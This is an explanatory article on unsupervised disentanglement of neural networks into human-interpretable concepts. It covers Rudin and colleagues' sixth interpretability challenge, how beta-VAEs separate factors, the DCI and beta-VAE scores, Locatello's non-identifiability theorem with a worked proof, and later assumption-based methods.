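# Unsupervised disentanglement of neural networks into human-interpretable concepts

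## What the challenge asks for

Unsupervised disentanglement tries to train a neural network so that each of its internal units represents one concept that a person can understand, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. A concept here is a property of the input that a person can recognise and name, even if someone has to point it out first, such as "lamp", "past tense" or a recurring shape in the structure of a material. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because it adjusts a network only to produce the right answers, and many internal arrangements can do that.

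In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) set ten grand challenges for building models whose reasoning people can follow from the start, rather than black boxes explained afterwards. The sixth is unsupervised disentanglement. In the abstract they ask for it in "complete or even partial" form, so a partial result would count.

### A constraint on the flow of information

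A neural network consists of layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before and outputs a single number, its activation. A layer of 500 neurons therefore turns a photograph into a list of 500 numbers, or a vector. This vector is a point in the layer's latent space, which has one axis per neuron.

Ideally, moving along one axis would change only one thing, such as how much lamp there is in the picture. Ordinary networks often don't work this way. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example from Bolei Zhou and others of a neuron that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Information about a single concept can also be spread across many neurons.

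The survey turns the ideal into a constraint. For a concept c and the neuron meant to carry it,

Signal(c, neuron) = Signal(c, layer)

where Signal(c, x) stands for the signal about c that passes through x. In words, all the information about lamps in that layer passes through the lamp neuron, and only through it. Rudin and colleagues give no formula for Signal, so anyone who wants to check the constraint has to choose a way of measuring it.

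One workable choice is a classifier, a small model that takes activations as input and predicts whether a photograph contains a lamp. If half of the test photographs contain a lamp, guessing scores 50%. Suppose we train three classifiers on each of three networks, one using the whole layer, one using only the lamp neuron, and one using every neuron except the lamp neuron. The figures below are invented.

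| Invented accuracies | Whole layer | Lamp neuron only | All other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 94% | 94% | 50% |
| Network B | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Network C | 94% | 66% | 93% |

Network A meets the challenge. Network C is the ordinary case, in which the layer holds plenty of information about lamps but the supposed lamp neuron holds only a little of it. In Network B, the equation holds because the lamp neuron is as informative as the whole layer, but the other neurons hold what amounts to a second copy of the information. Someone who switched off the lamp neuron and expected the network to lose its information about lamps could be badly wrong. The equation is therefore weaker than the verbal description, and the third classifier is needed to test the word "only".

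The equation compares the neuron with the whole layer, not with what is actually in the photograph. If the layer supports only 70% accuracy on lamps, a lamp neuron that also reaches 70% passes. Rudin and colleagues chose this standard deliberately, and they warn against simply training the neuron as a lamp detector. A network may need to detect only a lamp's light, not its body, and forcing it to detect whole lamps could make it perform worse.

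The 50% in the last column is too low a floor when objects tend to occur together. Lamps and beds often appear in the same rooms, so a classifier that reads a perfectly clean bed neuron will guess lamps better than chance, even though no information specific to lamps has leaked. A fair test needs either photographs in which lamps are as common without beds as with them (and likewise for nightstands, curtains and so on) or a floor higher than 50%. The constraint for lamps also doesn't prevent the lamp neuron from carrying information about airplanes. Ruling that out requires checking what else the neuron responds to.

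### With labels and without

Challenge 5 in the survey is the supervised version, in which people choose the concepts and supply labelled examples of each. One of its main methods is concept whitening, from *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020). The method first recentres and rescales a layer's activations so that no two axes correlate. It then rotates the axes so that the examples of each labelled concept activate their own axis as strongly as possible. Whitened activations stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so the second step doesn't undo the first.

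The method kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original networks' on Places365, a benchmark for recognising 365 kinds of scene. Chen and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative, which is to leave out the whitening and add a training penalty that makes the first few neurons classify the concepts. They measured how similar the activations for different concepts were, relative to the similarity within a concept, so a lower ratio means better separation. An ordinary network scored 0.94 and concept whitening scored 0.35. The network with the classification penalty scored 0.85, which shows that a layer can classify concepts well while its activations for them remain poorly separated.

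Concept whitening needs a set of examples for every concept. To label all the neurons in a layer of 500, somebody would have to think of 500 concepts and collect pictures of each. In practice, the method aligns a few axes with concepts and leaves the rest unconstrained to hold the remaining information.

Challenge 6 keeps the same constraint but removes the labels. Nobody specifies c beforehand, though it must still turn out to be a real concept. Rudin and colleagues have two situations in mind. In photographs of everyday scenes, people know most of the concepts, but there are too many to label. The existing labels are also uneven, because annotators mark what a particular task requires, usually objects, and leave out lighting and furniture style. In other fields, nobody knows the concepts.

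Their example of the second kind comes from metamaterials, which are engineered materials that get unusual physical properties from their fine geometry. The material here is a sheet tiled with copies of one small square, the unit cell. Each cell is a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, and each pixel is either soft (roughly a polymer) or stiff (roughly steel). Because the designs are symmetric, only 15 pixels can vary independently, which gives 2^15, or 32,768, possible cells. Some of these have a band gap, a range of frequencies at which the material reflects elastic waves instead of letting them through. The network predicts from a cell's design whether there is a band gap in the range an engineer cares about.

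An ordinary image network can make this prediction fairly well, but the engineer doesn't learn which geometry is responsible. In the network that Rudin and colleagues sketch, each neuron of one layer would represent one geometric pattern, and all the information about that pattern would pass through its neuron. The engineer could then see how much each pattern contributes to the prediction. The lamp test does not work here, because a classifier for a pattern needs cells labelled as having or lacking it, and nobody has named the patterns.

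That network is only a sketch, but Zhi Chen and Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the survey, have studied these materials using a different approach. In *How to See Hidden Patterns in Metamaterials with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Ogren and colleagues (2021) defined a set of small shapes, such as a bar four pixels long, and counted how often each fits inside the soft part of a cell. They then used small decision trees to predict band gaps from the counts. In a second method, they searched the roughly 14.3 million symmetric templates in which each pixel is soft, stiff or free, and kept a few that reliably produce a gap. These templates show closed loops of soft material with stiff pieces inside, and the loops get smaller as the target frequency rises.

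Engineers already knew that stiff inclusions in a softer material can open a band gap, so the patterns make sense in hindsight. This is encouraging evidence that there are unnamed concepts to find, but much weaker evidence that a neural network would find them unaided, because people had supplied the shapes for the trees and the format of the templates.

### Three sub-problems

The survey splits the challenge into three open questions, and the first (6.1) is how to measure success. Where some concepts are known, a researcher can train the network without the labels, then use them to check whether its units match the concepts. This check only covers labeled concepts, so if a unit has learned "cosy lighting" and the annotators only marked furniture, the score will not reflect it. The metamaterials have no such labels, and Rudin and colleagues point out that even materials scientists often could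 not identify the key patterns.

Researchers can at least test whether a discovered pattern is useful. Chen and colleagues used their templates to generate finer cells of 20 by 20 pixels. For the range from 0 to 10 kHz, every sampled design had the desired gap, compared with 18% of the designs chosen by an image network trained on the coarse cells. This is a good test of whether the patterns work, but it does not show whether each one is a single concept or whether another set would have worked as well.

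Sub-problem 6.2 concerns architectures with built-in assumptions about composition. Capsule networks group neurons into capsules, each of which represents a part or an object together with its position and orientation. Slot attention, introduced by Francesco Locatello and colleagues in 2020, gives the network a set of vectors called slots, which compete for regions of the image until, ideally, each slot holds one object. Both architectures rely on the assumption that a picture consists of separate objects that barely interfere with one another. But a band gap may depend on several patterns jointly. A pattern's position can also lose its meaning. Because the cells repeat, a large cross through the middle of a cell and a square around its border are the same design. Nobody knows what should replace objects as the building blocks for such cells.

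The third question (6.3) is how to find parts and wholes in realistic images. The survey's cautionary example is *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019), which describes a model with two stages. The first stage rebuilds an image from small movable templates, the parts, and the second tries to explain the arrangement of the parts by a smaller number of objects. On photographs of street numbers, the templates the model learned were strokes. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the model could not discover digits as concepts. They attribute this to its reliance on shapes that recur often, because real objects of one kind vary a lot in appearance.

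This is slightly harsh, because the strokes belong to the first stage, and digits, if the model finds them, should appear in the second. Kosiorek and colleagues clustered the outputs of the object capsules, matched the ten clusters to the ten digits, and got 55% of the photographs right, where guessing would give about 10%. The outputs therefore carry some information about the digits, but recovering it took a separate clustering step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy fell to 25%.

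Object discovery in natural photographs has since become possible but is still rough. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran an improved form of slot attention on COCO, a standard collection of cluttered everyday scenes, and compared each object's hand-drawn outline with the region of the best-matching slot. The average overlap was 36.7%, where 100% is a perfect fit. Even this result relied on image features from DINO, a network already trained on many unlabelled pictures.

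Models that learn from hand-drawn outlines do far better than slot methods. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured an overlap of 63.8% for one such model and 29.9% for the best slot method on synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. They argue that separating objects is largely a solved problem. That may be right for practical purposes, but it doesn't answer Challenge 6, because the outlines are labels. Work on parts and wholes also relies on labels. In *UnSAMv2*, Yu, Darrell and Wang (2025) needed only 6,000 unlabelled photographs to train a model that outlines anything from a small part to a whole object, but they started from SAM-2, which had learned from human-labelled outlines.

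Slots also differ from what the survey's constraint requires in a way that better overlap scores would not fix. The constraint requires a neuron that means "lamp" every time, whereas a slot is a whole vector. Slots are also interchangeable, as *FORLA* (2025) notes, so the third slot may hold a lamp in one photograph and a bed in the next.

### Two meanings of disentanglement

The survey's constraint concerns where information flows inside a network. Most research on disentanglement instead examines whether the units of a representation match the factors of variation, the quantities (position, colour, size) that generated the data. Rudin and colleagues switch from the first idea to the second without much comment. They state the constraint in terms of signal in a layer, and a page later describe a disentangled latent space as one made of "disjoint data generation factors".

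A layer can satisfy the constraint without representing every factor that generated the data. For example, a layer in a network that only has to recognise bedrooms may discard the colour of the walls. This doesn't violate the constraint, because no signal about wall colour is left to misplace. But the layer is missing a generating factor, because wall colour helped to produce the photographs and no unit records it. The two criteria can also differ when concepts are correlated. Beds and lamps often appear in the same room, and the constraint allows a bed neuron and a lamp neuron to be active together any number of times, provided each carries its own concept. Many methods that look for generating factors instead assume that the factors are statistically independent.

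The literature on factors includes the beta-VAE, a model that learns to compress images into a small number of units, and a 2019 theorem about what can be learned from data alone. Sparse autoencoders are closer to the survey's question because they start from the activations of a network already trained for another purpose.

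## How a beta-VAE separates factors

A beta-VAE rebuilds each image from a few numbers, and nobody specifies what each number should represent. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained one on pictures of simple shapes and found that separate numbers encoded position, size and rotation. This separation comes mostly from a penalty on the information the numbers carry and a simplification in how the network represents uncertainty.

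### From image to latent units and back

The model adapts the variational autoencoder (VAE), which processes an image x in four steps:

1. An encoder network takes in the image and outputs two numbers for each latent unit, a mean μ and a variance σ².
2. These numbers define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over possible latent values, q(z|x), the encoder's posterior. It has no correlations between units.
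3. The VAE draws a random value for each unit from this distribution. A unit with a small variance passes on its mean almost exactly, and a unit with a large variance passes on mostly noise.
4. A decoder network turns the drawn values back into an image.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise, on average over the images,

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rises as the reconstruction improves. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the encoder's posterior is from the prior p(z), and it is zero when the two are identical. The prior is a fixed Gaussian whose units are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE, and Higgins and colleagues raised it above 1.

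Averaged over the dataset, the KL term splits into two parts, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write as

average KL = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) || p(z))

The mutual information I(x;z) measures how much the latent values reveal about the input image. The distribution q(z) describes the latent values over the whole dataset. Because the prior's units are independent, dependence between units in q(z) adds to the second part. A larger β therefore penalizes both information and dependence more heavily.

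### The price of a unit

For a single unit and a single image, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). Take an invented unit whose variance is 0.01 for every image and whose squared mean averages 0.99 over the dataset. It costs

½(0.99 + 0.01 − ln 0.01 − 1) = 2.30 nats

where a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits. That is roughly enough to distinguish ten levels of, say, horizontal position. At β = 4 the same unit costs 9.21.

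An unused unit has mean 0 and variance 1 for every image, so its penalty is zero. A unit therefore stays in use only if it improves reconstruction by more than its penalty. A noisier unit can have a smaller penalty. For example, a unit with variance 0.25 and an average squared mean of 0.75 has a penalty of only 0.69 nats, or 2.77 at β = 4, but the decoder receives a much less precise value.

Encoding factors that change many pixels reduces reconstruction error the most per nat of information. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a simplified model that received the true factors of each picture and learned how much noise to add to each one. With a capacity of 3.1 nats, the model reproduced only the location of the shape. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

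*The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) derives an exact cut-off for a simplified VAE. A linear factor drops out once the variance it contributes to the data falls below β times the noise variance built into the decoder, so raising β from 1 to 4 quadruples the variance a factor must contribute to be kept. This is a crude way to choose concepts, because a small lamp in the corner of a photograph may matter to a person but change few pixels. Higgins and colleagues found that a high β can blur the reconstructions and lose factors with small visual effects.

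### Why the factors land on separate axes

The KL penalty explains why a VAE uses few units, but not why one unit should encode position and another size, when two mixtures of position and size would hold the same information. The prior doesn't favour either encoding, because a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, and the decoder can undo the rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, prove that rotating the latent space doesn't change the idealised objective.

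What breaks the tie is the missing correlations in step 2, which VAE designers generally adopted for computational convenience. Suppose the current decoder and a given image determine a true posterior, the distribution of latent values that Bayes' rule would give. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is 100 for position and 4 for size, so the image pins down position much more tightly. If each factor has its own axis, the encoder can match this distribution perfectly. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The precision matrix becomes

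[[52, 48], [48, 52]]

The 48s mean that uncertainty about one unit is tied to uncertainty about the other, which the encoder cannot express. Its best available fit keeps the two 52s and drops the 48s. Kalinin gives the formula for the resulting loss, half the difference between the summed logarithms of the diagonal entries and the logarithm of the determinant. The determinant is 52² − 48² = 400, so at β = 1 the loss is

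½ ln(2704/400) = 0.96 nats per image

Training can recover those 0.96 nats just by turning the axes back. If both precisions were 100, however, turning the axes would leave the matrix unchanged and lose no nats, so the axes would stay undetermined.

A larger β can strengthen the effect. In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Allen (2024) gives an identity linking the encoder's best precision to the decoder. For a linear decoder, the prior contributes a precision of 1, and the decoder's contribution is inversely proportional to β. With the same decoder at β = 4, the precisions in the example fall from 100 and 4 to 25.75 and 1.75. A 45-degree turn then produces a smaller mismatch, 0.72 nats, but the objective multiplies it by four, so the turn adds 2.87 nats to the loss.

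The theory is clearest for linear networks. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best linear VAE recovers the individual principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, provided their variances differ. Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise pushes nonlinear decoders towards local orthogonality, where small changes to different units alter the image in perpendicular directions. In their two-unit example, a 45-degree rotation raises the minimum damage the noise can do from 24.5 to 52.4, in arbitrary units.

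Rolínek and colleagues tested whether the separation disappears when the encoder can represent correlations. They used dSprites, the dataset of simple shapes from the 2017 paper. The beta-VAE's disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. Allen found that disentanglement broadly rose with β for the usual encoder but showed no clear trend for one that could represent correlations.

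Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, gave the encoder an even more flexible distribution, and scores dropped on every measure they reported. If independence between units were enough for disentanglement, scores should have risen, because a more flexible posterior can match the independent prior better. They also point to normalizing flows, invertible networks that are trained to turn data into independent Gaussian numbers but don't normally disentangle factors.

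The restricted encoder matters, but it favours directions that change pixels by different amounts, and these need not be concepts. Kalinin shows that one axis can carry both an object's class and some continuous variation when sharing gives a lower loss than using another unit. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) attributes disentanglement to pixel distances that happen to correlate with the factors chosen by a dataset's makers, instead of to special algorithmic choices. But the encoder experiments are hard to explain if the algorithm plays no part. More plausibly, the encoder encourages some alignment, and the pixel distances determine which one. This is only a tendency, because Allen's identity constrains the decoder on average over the posterior, not at every point, which may be why results are inconsistent in practice.

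### Changes to the penalty

Later methods kept the basic architecture but changed the training objective. AnnealedVAE, from Burgess and colleagues, penalises the gap between the KL term and a target that rises during training, so that the model can learn factors one at a time and the final reconstructions stay sharp. FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018) introduced in *Disentangling by Factorising*, keeps the ordinary KL term and adds a penalty on total correlation, the statistical dependence among the units, which a second network estimates. The beta-TCVAE, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), penalises the same quantity but estimates it from samples without the extra network. DIP-VAE, from Kumar and colleagues, pushes the units' covariance matrix over the dataset towards the identity matrix, in which every unit has variance 1 and no two units correlate.

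FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE penalize total correlation, a measure of dependence among the latent units, without increasing the penalty on the information those units carry about the input. But low total correlation isn't enough for disentanglement because, as Kim and Mnih point out, it is also zero when all but one of the units carry no information.

### Two ways of scoring the result

The beta-VAE score, from the 2017 paper, tests whether a factor that is held fixed can be identified from the units. The tester picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that share the same size while everything else varies. The encoder turns each image into its unit means. For every unit, the tester records the absolute difference between the two images and averages it over many pairs. If one unit encodes size, its average difference will be close to zero. A linear classifier then predicts from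 these averages which factor was fixed, and its accuracy is the score.

This test is fairly lenient. If the units ignore one factor completely, the classifier can still learn to identify that factor as the fixed one when no unit has an unusually small difference. The linear classifier can also combine evidence from several units, so a high score doesn't require one unit per factor. Kim and Mnih proposed a stricter replacement.

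DCI, proposed by Eastwood and Williams in 2018, gives separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. In the version that Locatello and colleagues use, the tester trains a model to predict each factor from all the units and records how important each unit was for the prediction.

| Invented importances | Position | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Unit 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

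Disentanglement measures whether each unit is important for only one factor, so each row of the table gets a score. Unit 1's importance is split 83% to 17% between the two factors. The entropy of this split is 0.65, on a scale from 0 (one factor has all the importance) to 1 (both have equal shares), so unit 1 scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. Unit 2 is important only for size, so it scores 1. Unit 1 has 60% of the total importance in the table and unit 2 has 40%, so the weighted average is 0.61.

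Completeness measures how much each factor relies on a single unit, so it is calculated down the columns. Position scores 1. Size has a 20% to 80% split with an entropy of 0.72, so it scores 0.28, and the average is 0.64. Informativeness is how accurately the models predict the factors, which cannot be calculated from the table. Completeness would be 1 and disentanglement 0 if unit 1 carried both factors and unit 2 carried neither.

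These two scores come close to the survey's constraint, since completeness penalises lamp information spread over several neurons and disentanglement penalises a lamp neuron that also carries information about airplanes. But if a second neuron holds an exact copy of the lamp information, the prediction model may use only one of the two, and the importance table will then miss the other. Both scoring methods also need the true factors, so neither solves sub-problem 6.1 for unnamed concepts.

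How disentangled a beta-VAE appears depends heavily on the score used. Simon and colleagues trained a beta-VAE ten times on dSprites and got an average beta-VAE score of 0.82 but a DCI disentanglement of only 0.19. On 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured objects in a simple room, the same measures gave 0.97 and 0.53.

### The 2017 results

Higgins and colleagues built their shapes dataset so that they would know every factor. It contains a heart, an oval and a square at 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Every combination appears once, which makes 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. Their beta-VAE had ten latent units and β = 4.

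| Method | beta-VAE score |
|---|---|
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| VAE (β = 1) | 61.6% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Principal components | 84.9% |
| beta-VAE (β = 4) | 99.2% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |

InfoGAN is also unsupervised, while DC-IGN uses some knowledge of the factors. The beta-VAE improved greatly on the ordinary VAE and matched DC-IGN without labels, which was impressive at the time. But its 99% on this test means less than it seems to, because an untrained network already scores 44% and ten principal components comfortably beat the ordinary VAE. Not every training run should be expected to reach 99% either. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared more than 12,000 models and found that random starting points matter a great deal.

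The individual units are more informative than the score. Two followed horizontal and vertical position, one followed size, and two shared rotation. Sharing rotation breaks the rule of one unit per factor, but it is understandable because rotation is circular and a single number would have to jump somewhere, such as from 359 degrees to 0.

The mechanism described above does not explain why the position axes align with horizontal and vertical. Moving a shape sideways or upwards changes about the same number of pixels, so the precisions should be similar and the axes free to rotate. They probably align this way because the positions evenly fill a square. Stretching each axis separately can turn this even distribution into the prior's Gaussian. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, in which an extreme value on one axis forces the other towards the middle, and stretching each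 axis separately cannot remove that dependence.

Choosing β also took some supervision. The factors stayed mixed when β was too low or too high. Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing it either by scoring candidate values with some labels or by looking at how the pictures change as each unit varies. The second method uses no labels but still requires a person who recognises the concepts.

### Concepts that occur together

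Rudin and colleagues name two limits of this line of work: its successes are on simple images, and realistic scenes contain objects that occur together, such as beds and lamps. The first limit persists, since researchers have evaluated the work almost exclusively on synthetic benchmarks, according to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026).

The second limit follows from the objective. Suppose the amount of bed and the amount of lamp in a photograph have a correlation of 0.8, and treat both as Gaussian. If a model has a separate unit for each, the units are dependent, which adds −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats to the KL term, or 2.04 at β = 4. Another model could use one unit for the total amount of bedroom furniture and another for the balance between bed and lamp. If beds and lamps vary equally, those units are uncorrelated and avoid this penalty. If beds and lamps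 also affect separate pixels equally strongly, the total and the balance are the principal components, so the pressure that aligns the axes also favours these mixed units. The survey's constraint would allow the separate bed and lamp units to be active together, but the beta-VAE's objective favours the mixed ones.

Something similar may have happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which Higgins and colleagues also trained a beta-VAE. They report units for skin colour and image saturation, and one whose pictures change from an elderly man to a younger woman. Age and sex are different concepts, but one would expect a beta-VAE to combine them if the two are correlated in the photographs.

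Correlations make the results harder to measure as well. Kim and Mnih say their score is unsuitable for dependent factors. It also requires samples in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary, and a collection of real bedrooms may not contain the necessary combinations.

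## Why data alone cannot settle the concepts

Correlated factors are difficult for a beta-VAE. But even if the factors are independent, Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no amount of unlabelled data can determine the true factors without further assumptions.

Their Theorem 1 concerns two or more factors z = (z₁, ..., z_d) whose joint density is the product of their separate densities, which is what independence means. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f that turn z into new coordinates f(z) such that:

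- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so the new coordinates are also independent.
- Every new coordinate depends on every old one. Formally, the derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.

Suppose a generator g turns factors z into images, so x = g(z). A second generator that takes the new coordinates f(z), undoes f and then applies g would produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that uses only images therefore cannot distinguish the two generators. But a representation with one unit for each original factor would thoroughly mix the new coordinates, so the method's answer must be wrong for at least one generator.

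Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data cannot settle the concepts, although it does let supervised methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers converge. The problem is not identifiable, which means that the data and the stated assumptions allow solutions that differ by more than harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the units.

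### The proof in four steps

The proof builds f as follows:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile. Each factor is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian. The factors are now independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Multiply the vector of factors by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect space without changing lengths, and a standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so the results are again independent standard Gaussians.
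4. Undo step 2 and then step 1 for each coordinate. Every coordinate now has its original distribution again.

Only step 3 mixes the factors. To find a suitable matrix, take a vector v of length 1 and set A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. For two factors and v = (0.5, 0.866), this gives

A = [[0.5, −0.866], [−0.866, −0.5]]

The off-diagonal entries are −2v_i v_j. The published proof drops the 2, but the argument only needs these entries to differ from zero.

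Suppose a shape's position and size are independent standard Gaussians, so that steps 1, 2 and 4 change nothing. A shape with position 1 and size 0 has the new coordinates (0.5, −0.866). Moving it to position 2 without changing its size changes both new coordinates, giving (1, −1.732). But each new coordinate still has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and their covariance is −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, so the distribution of the images gives no reason to prefer position and size over the mixtures.

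Rotating independent Gaussian factors of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, but rotating the evenly filled square of positions in dSprites would visibly change its shape. The proof avoids this by converting the factors to Gaussians before the rotation and back afterward. For example, take a position of 0.84 and a size of 0.50, both on a uniform scale. Step 2 converts them to the Gaussian values (1, 0), step 3 rotates these to (0.5, −0.866), and step 4 converts the result back to the uniform scale, giving (0.69, 0.19). Raising only the position to 0.98 changes both new coordinates, to (0.84, 0.04), yet over the whole dataset the new coordinates still fill the square evenly.

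### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows any generator. The second generator in the proof has to invert f before it produces any data, and natural processes may not work in such a roundabout way. An assumption that excludes such generators could make the factors identifiable. Locatello and colleagues make this point and call for assumptions about both the model and the data. Assumptions about the model make training favour particular solutions, and assumptions about the data make those solutions match the true factors. A beta-VAE's restricted encoder supplies an assumption about the model, which makes training favour certain axes. The theorem implies that these axes cannot be right for every dataset, but they could still be right for photographs of bedrooms.

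The proof also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already published a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown mixture. The newer proof adds an explicit way to construct fully mixed coordinates.

Concept whitening uses labelled examples to resolve a similar ambiguity. Challenge 6 has no such examples, so resolving the ambiguity requires an assumption instead.

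In the survey's section on Challenge 6, Rudin and colleagues do not cite the theorem and write that generative models can separate factors without supervision "based purely on statistical independence of these factors in the data". Independence cannot be the full explanation, because the mixed coordinates are just as independent. They also credit methods that maximise the mutual information between the latent units and the images, but a one-to-one change of coordinates leaves mutual information unchanged. They come closer to the difficulty in sub-problem 6.1, where they acknowledge that when the concepts are unknown, people may not know which inductive bias to add.

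### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested how often existing methods succeed on actual datasets, which the theorem does not predict. They compared six methods: the beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same architecture, with ten latent units. The datasets included dSprites and three harder versions of it, one of which had patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background.

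On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the lucky runs without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear link between the scores and several quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL term and total correlation. They then used labels to choose a method and setting on one dataset, and compared the choice with a randomly selected model. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 trials in which the choice did at least as well as the random model.

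| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

One random choice would beat another about half the time, so tuning on one dataset helps only a little on a different one. This is a problem for Challenge 6, where the obvious plan would be to tune a method on labelled pictures and then apply it to a material whose patterns nobody has named.

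As the penalties got stronger, the latent values sampled during training generally became less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation, and these generally became more correlated. One version of DIP-VAE was an exception because it penalises correlations among the means directly.

Many researchers also hoped that disentangled units would reduce the labelled data needed for later tasks. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They advise caution about this result because the models were not reliably disentangled. Their commentary also cites work that found disentanglement had benefits for fairness and abstract visual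 reasoning.

The experiment used one architecture and fairly simple images, so better assumptions might still work. In the extended version of the study, Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 models and added a dataset of real images of a robotic arm. Their main conclusions stayed the same.

### Assuming that distances are preserved

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, accept that assumptions are necessary and propose two fairly general ones. The first is local isometry, which means that a small step in any direction in latent space changes the image by a distance equal to the step's length. Equivalently, JᵀJ = I, where J is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. Each factor may first need stretching onto a suitable scale.

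Local isometry rules out the curved remapping in the uniform example. Raising the position by 0.14, from 0.84 to 0.98, moved the new coordinates a distance of 0.21, so if the first generator preserves distances, the second cannot.

Assuming that distances are preserved does not help in the Gaussian example, because the matrix A also preserves them. Horan and colleagues therefore also assume that the independent factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian. Mixtures of such factors tend to be more Gaussian than the factors themselves, so linear ICA can recover the original axes by finding the least Gaussian directions.

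Their method combines two older algorithms, Hessian eigenmaps and ICA. Hessian eigenmaps finds each image's nearest neighbours, uses principal components to fit local axes to each neighbourhood, and joins these into one coordinate system. Given infinite data, it recovers the factors up to a linear mixture, which ICA then undoes.

Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of realistic images generated by StyleGAN2. Two factors varied in each set, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. The method recovered both factors in all eight sets, while the autoencoders they compared it with did no better than principal components. For one set of cat images, the average correlation between the recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

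This result is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Horan and colleagues varied directions in StyleGAN2 that an earlier method had already identified as interpretable, and they sampled each one evenly and independently. They also used 3,000 images for only two factors, or about 55 values per factor. Sampling ten factors at the same density would require about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ images (3,000⁵).

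Researchers can partly check local isometry without knowing the concepts, by testing whether the distances between similar images match the distances between their latent positions. Horan and colleagues used this test to choose the number of neighbours. Researchers can also check whether the recovered units look independent and non-Gaussian.

But units can pass these tests without being concepts. Horan and colleagues note that an isometric coordinate system can approximate any smooth surface of data as closely as desired, so such a system exists whether or not its axes mean anything to a person. They could confirm that the axes were right only because they had chosen the factors themselves.

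### Assuming that factors act at right angles

Simon and colleagues drop the requirement of equal distances. They assume that small changes to different factors alter the image in perpendicular directions, by any amount. They also restrict how these directions turn from place to place, by requiring that varying several factors together reveal nothing that varying them one at a time would miss.

Requiring factors to act in perpendicular directions is not enough to determine what the factors are. For example, a ball's position on a field can be given by Cartesian coordinates (x and y) or polar coordinates (distance and angle from a fixed point). In both systems, small changes to the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions.

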